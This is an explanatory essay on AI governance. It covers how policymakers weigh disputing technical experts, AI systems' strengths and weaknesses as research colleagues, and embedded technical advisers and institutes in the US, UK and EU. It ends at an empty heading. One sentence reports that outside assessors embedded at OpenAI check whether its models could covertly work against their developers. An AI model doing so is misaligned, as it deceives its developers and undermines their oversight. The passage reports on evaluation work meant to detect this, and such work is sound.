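Technical colleagues disagree with outside experts and with each other. For example, a network engineer at an AI company might say that nobody will train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP across small sites this decade, while an academic who designs decentralised training methods says somebody will within two years. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson who can't judge such a dispute directly might still have good reason to believe one side. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

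A layperson can't check most of the premises in a technical argument, but she can see how each side handles objections. If the academic answers every objection and the engineer answers none, Goldman thinks it reasonable to suspect that the academic knows more. He warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, which come easily to skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses. A team could reduce that problem by asking each of them for a written answer to the other's best point. The engineer might write that separate copies of a model drift apart, and the academic might cite runs in which they hardly did. If the engineer then objects that those models were a hundredth of the size, the academic's reply is the one to read most carefully.

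Counting the experts on each side is less useful than it looks. Goldman shows why with probabilities. Call the academic's claim H. Her opinion is evidence for H to the extent that she is more likely to hold it if it is true than if it is false:

P(she believes H, if H is true) / P(she believes H, if H is false)

Suppose those chances are 80% and 20%, which gives a ratio of 4. A team that started at 50% should move to 80%. A second expert who agrees multiplies the ratio by a similar fraction, but both of its chances now take into account that the academic already believes H. The result depends on how the second expert came to agree:

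| Second expert | Chance of agreeing if H is true | Chance of agreeing if H is false | Combined ratio | Team's confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 4 | 80% |
| Mostly repeats the academic | 90% | 90% | 4 | 80% |
| Follows her but catches some errors | 90% | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| Works it out separately | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |

Agreement with an academic adds no evidence if it comes from someone who would be just as likely to agree with her when she is wrong. Five of her former students who use her software could all agree with her and barely change the team's estimate, while one person who runs long-distance networks and reached the same view through that work might change it a lot.

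Degrees and job titles are one kind of appraisal of the experts' competence. Goldman counts them as a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider basic. They don't help much here, since both people are qualified. It would be more useful to ask other specialists which of the two they would consult about networks and which about training methods.

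Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can't say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, it took expertise to forecast in 2023 how large decentralised training runs would be by 2026, but someone with very little expertise can check the forecast. The team should look for such forecasts from both experts. It may not find any, because many people never put a number and a date to what they expect. If so, it can ask both experts for forecasts now, which will help with the next paper but won't settle the current one.

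*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, accepts that laypeople can't settle technical disputes themselves, but argues that assessing the experts won't reliably give them a better justified judgment either. The example partly supports this, because the signs are weak and can conflict, and a team can easily give most weight to those that favour the answer it wanted.

Goldman's layperson, unlike a member of a mixed team, has to judge the experts alone. He contrasts her with scientists, who judge one another by *calibration*. A scientist compares a colleague's claims with what she already knows, then relies on the colleagues who pass to judge people further from her own field. A team with an engineer can do the same. An engineer with no special knowledge of decentralised training can still check the memory arithmetic in both experts' papers and ask a trusted former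 colleague about the rest. A technical colleague may therefore be worth having on the team even if they can't answer the technical question themselves.

### When the experts work for AI companies

Many of the people who know most about large training runs work for companies that the rules would bind. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may not reflect bias, since a company has reason to sponsor studies of its most promising drugs. But a reader still learns less from a favourable report when nearly all the reports from that source are favourable.

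In the dispute over decentralised training, the company engineer's interests could favour either answer. An employer that has spent billions on giant data centres benefits if investors think training requires them, while one that dislikes compute thresholds benefits if legislators think the thresholds are easy to evade. The academic has interests too, because grants depend on the method looking promising, and Goldman notes that whole research communities may exaggerate their evidence to outsiders for this reason. It helps to ask what each person would lose by giving the opposite answer. If the engineer's employer opposes thresholds and the engineer still says evasion is impractical, that view deserves more weight because it goes against the company's interest.

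Outside specialists who work inside a company are more independent than employees, but the company still controls much of what they can report. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

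Mowshowitz thinks highly of all four assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The rule about conversations probably matters most for a policy team, because an Apollo staff member may know the answer to a governance researcher's question but not be free to give it.

### AI systems as the technical colleague

A think tank without engineers can now ask an AI system to do some engineering work, but the think tank's staff need to know which parts the system does well. Two tests from 2026 gave very different results.

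*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can design good machine learning experiments, using eight research problems, each with a score to improve. The model under test described an experiment in words to a second model, which wrote all the code, ran it on one H100 and reported the result. The first model then decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 experts, at least two per problem, to work through the same coding model, and kept the best human attempt on each problem.

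Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by how much computing each needed to reach the same score. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. A small think tank might be able to run an experiment at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

The arrangement also resembles a mixed team in which one member chooses the experiments and another writes the code. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well when it directed a separate coder as when it did everything itself (0.84 and 0.80 times the experts' efficiency). So it seems possible to direct technical work well without writing the code. But the model had good judgment about experiments, as did the human experts, who all had research experience. A lawyer directing the same coder could rely on the coder's skill but would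 lack that judgment.

The models also had a clear target, which governance researchers rarely have. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they would calculate the score. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never attempted this version, so they might have done worse too. Still, such drops would be expected if working out the question is a large part of the job. A governance question like "How well will decentralised training work?" is even vaguer, because it has no score at all.

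Judging which research is worth doing seems to be harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, ten safety researchers scored them, and the test used 92 pairs where the preference was clear. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers and 50% for random guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models is unreliable.

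The models made some of these errors because they often judged a proposal by how well it answered the short motivating question it was generated from, although Baig and colleagues had told them not to. They did this especially when both proposals came from the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. This matters a good deal for policy work, because a team may have asked the wrong question and would be poorly served by a colleague who sticks to it. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

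The human judgments in *TASTE* were also unreliable. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. After they talked in pairs, they agreed 49% of the time overall and 68% of the time on the judgments they felt strongly about, which were the only ones Baig and colleagues kept. A commenter on *TASTE*'s LessWrong page calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. A policy team that asks one safety researcher for a quick view of a proposal should expect the next one to disagree about half the time.

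Neither test covers the work that makes a technical colleague most useful in the decentralised training example. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models their problems and didn't test whether the models could choose one. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers, so a model that was right when the researchers were wrong would have scored lower. Neither test required a model to turn a legislator's worry into a technical question, or to notice that a lawyer had misread the word "inefficient".

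Other evidence from 2026 suggests a similar division of strengths. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a biology exercise in which the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging how new an idea was and which technical details mattered most. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

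A policy researcher can still use a current model to explain a paper on decentralised training, do the memory calculation and write the code for a small experiment. She should ask it early what information is needed to answer her question, since the reply may mention model size while she can still change the scope. She should also ask how much a result varies when she repeats the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best human experts measured this variation first, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely ran anything twice.

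She should be careful about treating several models as independent experts. Claude and ChatGPT were trained on much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. By Goldman's calculation, the second model's agreement could then add almost no evidence. The companies that make them would also have to obey many of the rules she is asking about.

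## Technical advisers inside governments and legislatures

Governance researchers write most of their proposals for people who will later change the wording, often in a hurry. Some governments and legislatures therefore employ technical specialists of their own. An *embedded adviser* works inside a policymaking body and answers to it day to day, unlike a consultant or an expert witness:

| | Who sets the questions | When the body hears the answer | Whom the specialist answers to |
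|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded adviser | The office, though the adviser can raise a problem nobody asked about | While the wording can still change | The legislator or agency |
| Outside consultant | The office, in a contract | On an agreed date | The client, until the contract ends |
| Expert witness | Committee members, at a hearing | Usually after somebody has drafted the bill | Their own employer |

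In the US Congress, an adviser may work for one member or for a committee. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* explains that a member's personal staff cover everything the office deals with, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting. Members don't have time to become experts on every subject, so they rely heavily on people they trust. Even a fairly junior adviser can therefore have a lot of influence.

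### A compute threshold reaches the office

In June 2026, two members of the House released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

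Suppose a shorter bill that imposes similar duties reaches a senator's office nine days before a committee votes on amendments. It covers any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total to train a model. The office's technical adviser used to be a machine learning engineer.

1. The senator's legislative director asks her whether 10²⁶ is the right number. She asks what the senator wants it to do, and learns that the aim is to cover the few companies with the most capable models and leave startups alone.
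2. She knows that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that number, so she suggests a lower threshold combined with a test of revenue or research spending.
3. She notices that the bill doesn't define "train". A company might spend 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the bill covers the company only if both stages count. She drafts a definition that includes both.
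4. She phones an engineer at an AI company, an academic and an official who tests models, and asks each of them how they would get round her definition.
5. She works out who would enforce the bill. If ten developers each send in two audits a year, and two specialists need three weeks to review each one, the reviews will take 120 weeks of specialist time. The agency would need nearly three full-time people for this alone, and the bill provides no money for them.
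6. The evening before the vote, a lobbyist proposes replacing "in total" with "in a single training run" and calls it a clarification. In her example neither stage reaches 10²⁶ by itself, so the company would escape. She has a few minutes to explain this to the senator.
7. The senator may accept the change anyway, because another member's vote depends on it. The adviser can argue in private but can't publish an objection.

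A consultant could have done the second and third steps, and a witness could have warned the committee about the missing definition. But the lobbyist's amendment would probably have got through if nobody in the building had understood it. The adviser's engineering experience helped her recognise the trick quickly, though a lawyer who had read carefully about how companies train models could have seen it too. 80,000 Hours asks for about that lawyer's level of technical fluency, and puts as much weight on knowing how bills pass and on being trusted.

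### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress had its own office of technical advisers for two decades. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a congressman who complained in 1972, the year Congress created the office, that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch's experts. The office had 42 staff and $2 million in fiscal 1974. By 1995 it had $21.3 million and a legal limit of 143 staff, and it relied heavily on contractors. It produced about 750 reports and other papers.

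A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office. Committee chairs could request a study, for themselves or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member, but ordinary members could not. The reports set out options and their consequences without recommending one, so that members could use them whatever their politics.

The best evidence of the Office of Technology Assessment's value comes from people who used it. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, which argues for reviving the office, cites a 1990 survey in which half of the congressional staff who responded found it "very" useful and none found it "not useful". A 1993 study by the think tanks American Enterprise Institute and Brookings found that members of both parties considered it highly credible. Lawmakers were still citing the office's 1993 report on weapons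 of mass destruction in November 2001, after someone mailed anthrax to a Senate office. This evidence shows that Congress valued and used the office's work, but not how much the work improved the resulting laws.

Critics complained most often that the office was slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after the decision. But this kind of work can be faster. Germany's parliament kept its own equivalent, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

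Accusations of bias did more political damage. In the 1980s the office doubted that President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles would work. In a paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of setting out to discredit the plan, but also praised the office's quality controls. Rush Holt, a physicist who later sat in Congress, thought the office had simply reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

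Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, though it had had a high reputation with both parties two years earlier. Ron Packard, who led the cut in the House, said that the office had done a good job but that other agencies could do the same work.

### What Congress uses instead

Congress gradually passed the work to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. In 2002 Congress paid for a trial study of biometrics for border control. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. By mid-2026 the team had more than 100 staff, and Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute described it to Transformer as "better than nothing".

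GAO's own figures mostly count activity. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, gives a larger figure of over 640 instances of "technical assistance" in a year, but this covers help from any part of GAO on any subject, and about a third of it concerned the law on government spending. Brown, GAO's acting head, also gives examples of laws that GAO's work influenced, on subjects such as Medicaid, warships and payments to dead people, but none is about AI. Eight of the 44 technology assessments that the team has finished or begun since 2019 have artificial intelligence in the title.

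The team's future depends on a budget dispute. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would give GAO $860 million, nearly 6% more than last year, while the House committee's version would cut its funding by 25%. Current funding runs out on 11 December. Even under the Senate draft, GAO would have about 10% fewer staff than in 2024. Almost 200 employees have already left, and FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* lists its information technology group among the worst affected.

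Congress never repealed the law that created the old office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. On 29 October 2026, five House members from both parties introduced a bill to revive it as the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes terms that address the old complaints. Any member could ask for help without the board's approval and would get a reply within 14 days. The board would have to balance formal studies between the parties as far as practicable, and the office would report how many requests it had handled for each party. The office could also appoint outside experts for up to a year.

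The bill doesn't specify funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports that the most recent request was $6 million, but Zach Graves, who has argued since 2018 for reviving the office, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Similar bills have failed since 2019, and this one will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

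### Fellows

Fellowships place specialists in government offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973. TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts on emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Fellows usually stay for a year or two, and the programme often pays them, so they cost the office little or nothing. In federal agencies, where hiring can take months, fellowships also let people skip many of the usual hurdles, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*.

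Fellowship programmes can point to bills their fellows worked on and to former fellows in senior jobs. These successes are weak evidence of what a fellow adds, because an office that wants a fellow already cares about technology and might have done the same work anyway. A fairer test would compare offices that asked for a fellow and got one with offices that asked and didn't. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

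The main dispute is over who funds the fellowships. Some critics say that fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Others have objected to Horizon's early funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that spends heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. A funder can influence the advice without telling fellows what to say, by supporting a programme that selects people who already share its priorities, and an understaffed office may take whoever is free.

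Defenders of these fellowships can reply that the office chooses its fellow and directs the work, and that its advice wouldn't be neutral without fellows either. Companies already offer briefings, and Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year and Google $16.5 million. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly a good thing, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for brainpower when it "can just hire it itself".

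No good evidence shows whether funders have changed what fellows advise. Kosar's question points to the best solution, which is for Congress to pay for the posts. Until it does, offices could at least disclose who pays each fellow and keep fellows off bills that directly affect their funder. Transformer's reporting on this subject needs the same disclosure, since Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

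A single adviser can also become a bottleneck, because every technical question has to wait for that person, even questions outside their specialty. Legislators can also use the adviser's involvement to deflect criticism. In the case above, the senator could accept the lobbyist's amendment and still tell reporters that a machine learning engineer had reviewed the bill. The old Office of Technology Assessment offered some protection against this because outsiders could compare its published reports with what Congress did, which they can't do with a fellow's private memo. An adviser trusted with an early draft usually can't discuss it publicly, so it helps if the office also asks an outside body to publish an opinion on the most important points.

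Offices lose some of what fellows learn when placements are short. A Congress lasts two years, so a fellow who helps draft a bill may leave before it passes, and the next fellow may not know why its definition of training includes reinforcement learning. But technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and a newcomer from a laboratory may know things that a permanent adviser has missed. An office can have both continuity and current knowledge by pairing a fellow with permanent staff and having the fellow write down the reasons for each technical choice.

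### The American and British institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both employ people who test advanced models. The American body, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a government loan, which raises CAISI's figure to about $15 million this year, and says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.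 The US government also gets technical knowledge about AI from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does research on measuring AI systems. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Congress's spending package for the year set aside at least $55 million for that research.

One sign of what the institutes achieve is how often developers credit them with finding faults. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is better evidence than a count of meetings, because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. The evidence is still incomplete, because companies choose what to publish and the American centre may have reported problems privately.

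The American centre has struggled more with influence than with skill. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but nobody in the government has a legal duty to listen to the centre. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. The centre seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision, which a handful of presidential advisers and cabinet members were fighting over.

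The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but its staff have better access. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

The American centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Chris Fall took over and left after three months, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports. The head of the centre's parent agency has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

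In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House. According to ABC News, the centre's officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more attention and money, critics fear that politics will influence its findings, and both could happen. The move might fix the problem seen in June, when the people making the decision paid little attention to the tests. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the White House is following its advice or changing it.

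A House committee has unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

### The EU AI Office

The EU has given its technical staff more legal power. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model to test it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break the rules. *Position* notes that the office particularly emphasized technical expertise in its first round of hiring.

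A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office. The members keep their jobs, so they resemble consultants more than embedded advisers. But they can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model without waiting to be asked, which consultants rarely can. Being able to raise an issue unprompted helps with problems that officials don't know they have, such as how quickly Nvidia could alter a finished chip. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so it is too early to judge whether this arrangement works better than the British one.

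### Pay and the supply of specialists

Reuel and her co-authors argue in *Position* that governments lack the technical staff to set priorities for AI, turn them into precise rules and enforce those rules. They cite American data showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government, while over 65% went to companies and more than 25% to universities.

Those figures come from a survey published in 2017, well before the current competition for AI researchers. They count only new PhDs, so they leave out engineers without doctorates and people who move into government later. The paper says there is little evidence on how prepared governments are. More recent figures, such as those on departures from GAO, cover single agencies and don't show how many technical posts governments have failed to fill.

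Regulators that are short of staff often rely on private auditors and standards bodies. According to Reuel and her co-authors, there are still too few independent auditors, and standards bodies depend mostly on contributions from the industry their standards will bind.

A regulator can employ engineers and still fail to understand a particular system. *Position* cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose engineers didn't fully grasp the risks of the flight-control software later implicated in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The software was wrongly classed as low-risk, so it received less scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed to the failure.

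Governments can't match what AI companies pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that this made it hard to recruit people who could test models. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted money to attract talented people for "tours of duty". If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the American centre's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The UK has exempted its institute from the usual civil service pay limits.

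But many advisory jobs don't require the people companies pay most. Kosar accepts that a congressional office won't attract leading researchers, but thinks people who know much more than the average legislator would still improve its work. The adviser who caught the lobbyist's amendment needed to understand how developers train models, as many thousands of engineers do. Testing a new frontier model for dangerous abilities is harder, and higher pay probably matters more for that work. Even so, some leading researchers accept lower pay. In July 2026, the American centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

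Governments make the shortage worse when they reject people for having worked in the industry. The White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk cites. His background was a conflict of interest, because the centre tests Anthropic's models. But most people with recent experience of building such models got it at a few companies. The centre could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic and still used his knowledge of other companies' models.

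## Whether machine learning credentials buy credibility with policymakers

People in AI governance usually expect a machine learning background to help them with policymakers. Many think that a degree in the subject or a job at an AI company makes policymakers listen, regardless of what the person knows. If so, a researcher might want one of these credentials even if she learned nothing useful from it. But a job history can also count against someone, as when Collin Burns lost a government post because of a former employer.

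A credential of this kind is different from *credibility*, which is the degree to which an audience believes a speaker, whether or not the speaker deserves it. Expertise, credentials and credibility can each occur alone:

- **Expertise:** A self-taught programmer has spent three years testing models for biological risks. She knows the subject well but has no degree or employer to mention, and legislators' offices don't answer her emails.
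- **A credential:** A salesman took a master's in machine learning in 2012 and has sold advertising software ever since. He couldn't explain how developers train a chatbot, and a committee ignores him because his company opposes its bill.
- **Credibility:** A senator has trusted an old colleague's judgement for twenty years and follows him on AI bills, though he has no technical training and misunderstands compute thresholds.

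Audiences also assume speakers have training they never claimed. In May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM about regulating AI. Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, complained in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that officials defer too readily to people like these, and described the three as "a trio of computer scientists". Altman had left Stanford without a degree, Marcus had trained as a cognitive scientist, and Montgomery was a lawyer.

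### The argument and its premises

The claim that credentials win trust whatever their holders know depends on four premises:

- Policymakers can't check technical statements for themselves.
- They therefore rely on cues, which are signs of whom to believe or what position to take.
- A machine learning degree or job is such a cue.
- Having that degree or job is only weak evidence of knowing the answer to the question at hand.

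Without the last premise, policymakers who trusted credentials would simply be trusting people who know.

Social scientists couldn't rank the answers in Collins's test, which is a reason to believe that policymakers can't check technical statements. But legislators also lack time, and that may matter more. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, recalls that in 1971 the Texas House unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control". A member had proposed the resolution as a prank, and catching it took no technical knowledge. Zelizer adds that legislators have far more information than they can use and don't know which of it to trust. An office with a technical adviser can check some claims, so the idea that policymakers can't check technical statements is most plausible for offices without one.

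A machine learning degree can be a weak sign that an adviser knows the answer to a policymaker's question. Suppose 100 people offer a legislator advice on how quickly a chipmaker could slow down a finished chip, and 20 of them know the answer. Suppose also that 16 of those 20 have a machine learning degree, as do 32 of the other 80. If the legislator picks at random from the 48 people with the degree, her chance of choosing someone who knows the answer is 33%, compared with 20% if she picks from all 100.

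The degree might be a much better guide to who knows how developers train chatbots. If only 10% of the people who didn't know the answer had the degree, 16 of the 24 degree holders (67%) would know it. These numbers are invented, but the astronomers' poor results on questions about gravitational waves suggest that the difference between neighbouring subjects can be large.

### What recruiters hear in Washington

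The most direct evidence that machine learning credentials impress policymakers comes from career advisers. 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy* cites conversations with experts working in Washington, who said policy employers can be keen to hire people with credentials the holders might consider modest, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning.

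This testimony comes from an organisation that recruits for the field. The article invites technical readers to apply for the organisation's advice and directs them to its job board. It doesn't name the experts, count them or say whether any disagreed. The experts may well be right, since people who hire in Washington know what they look for, but an organisation that wants more engineers in policy has little reason to seek out engineers whom policymakers ignored.

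The finding is also about hiring. An office may want a computer science graduate because she can do the work, which would show that employers value knowledge. 80,000 Hours says elsewhere that people with modest credentials often find their knowledge is highly valued. Showing that the credential itself wins trust would require comparing people who know the same things but have different degrees, which is hard to do through interviews with employers.

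### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested how legislators respond to outreach about AI. Schiff and Schiff preregistered the study by recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions at random. Two versions gave expert information with a fact sheet, two told a story, and two, the controls, gave only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. In each pair, one version emphasised economic and international competition and the other emphasised ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff then recorded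 whether anyone at each office clicked through to read more, registered for a December webinar on AI, or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the control and stories raised it by 34%, a difference small enough that Schiff and Schiff call the two equally effective. If 10% of control offices had engaged, for example, the rates would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. Schiff and Schiff also report that the competition and ethics versions did equally well among legislators of both parties.

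This study varied the message but sent every email from the same think tank. It therefore can't show whether an office would have been more likely to respond to an engineer than to a lawyer, though people sometimes take it as evidence about credentials. It does count against the related idea that technical content gets special attention because AI is a technical subject. A click also doesn't mean that anyone believed the email, and part of the gain over the control may have come from linking to something more interesting than an organisation's home page. The study took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, when far fewer people were writing to legislators about AI.

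Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. This is mildly encouraging for a researcher without credentials, because a good story sent to the right office may draw as much engagement as a technical briefing would.

### Changing the name on the advice

A proper test of whether machine learning credentials make advice more credible would keep the advice the same and vary the credentials of the person who appears to give it. No published experiment seems to have done this with policymakers and advice on AI, so the closest evidence comes from other topics and audiences.

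Carey Doberstein, a political scientist, ran an experiment on civil servants in British Columbia, which he describes in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter*. Policy analysts read excerpts from research on the minimum wage and on a tax policy, and rated each excerpt's credibility on a four-point scale. Half saw the true authors, and the other half saw authors that Doberstein had switched at random.

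When Doberstein attributed an excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, to academics at the University of Toronto, the odds that an analyst would put it in a higher credibility category nearly quadrupled. If 25% of analysts would otherwise have rated it at least "somewhat credible", quadrupling the odds would raise that share to 57%. For an excerpt by Toronto economists, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when analysts thought it came from a left-wing think tank. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe* (Doberstein, 2016) reports the same pattern among 701 analysts in four provinces.

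These large effects support the premise that policymakers rely on cues. The participants were professional analysts whose job is to assess research, so inability to follow the text can't be the whole explanation. Doberstein told UBC's news service that many officials seemed to be "taking shortcuts" (*Do think tanks matter*, 2016). The shortcut was partly sensible, because a think tank that always reaches conclusions its supporters like deserves some suspicion, and the analysts had only an excerpt to go on.

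The result may help AI governance researchers more in choosing an employer than in choosing a degree. Doberstein changed the institution named on the research and didn't test whether a degree in economics would have helped the Fraser Institute's researchers. A researcher at a think tank with a known political position might gain more credibility from publishing with a university than from a master's in machine learning.

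Cues that work in one country may fail in another. *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence* (Guedes-Neto) describes an experiment that invited nearly 9,000 officials in Peru, India and Tanzania to learn about a website summarising academic research. Some invitations came from American researchers and others from similar local researchers. Officials responded more to the Americans in Peru, but not in India or Tanzania. Telling officials that colleagues in their ministry were already interested made them less interested, the opposite of what usually happens with the public.

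Experiments that vary the source of messages about AI, or use AI as the source, have so far tested members of the public. In April 2026, Zhang gave 635 Chinese adults information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies (data for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read the same policy message after being told that its author was an expert AI model, that its author was a human policy expert, or nothing about its author. The message was no less persuasive when they thought an AI had written it. Doberstein, by contrast, found large effects, but he measured credibility rather than changes of opinion, and readers may distrust a source and still find its argument convincing.

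A machine learning background could also count against a speaker. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. Legislators who share these doubts may not be impressed by a speaker who used to build AI models.

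The missing experiment would be inexpensive. A researcher with degrees in both law and machine learning could send every state legislative office the same email about AI, truthfully signing half with one degree and half with the other, and compare the reply rates. With about 3,650 offices in each group and a response rate near 10%, she could reliably detect a difference of around two percentage points. Because the experiment would measure only replies, she would need a follow-up survey to find out whether the degree she listed affected how much the offices believed her.

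### Whose lead legislators follow

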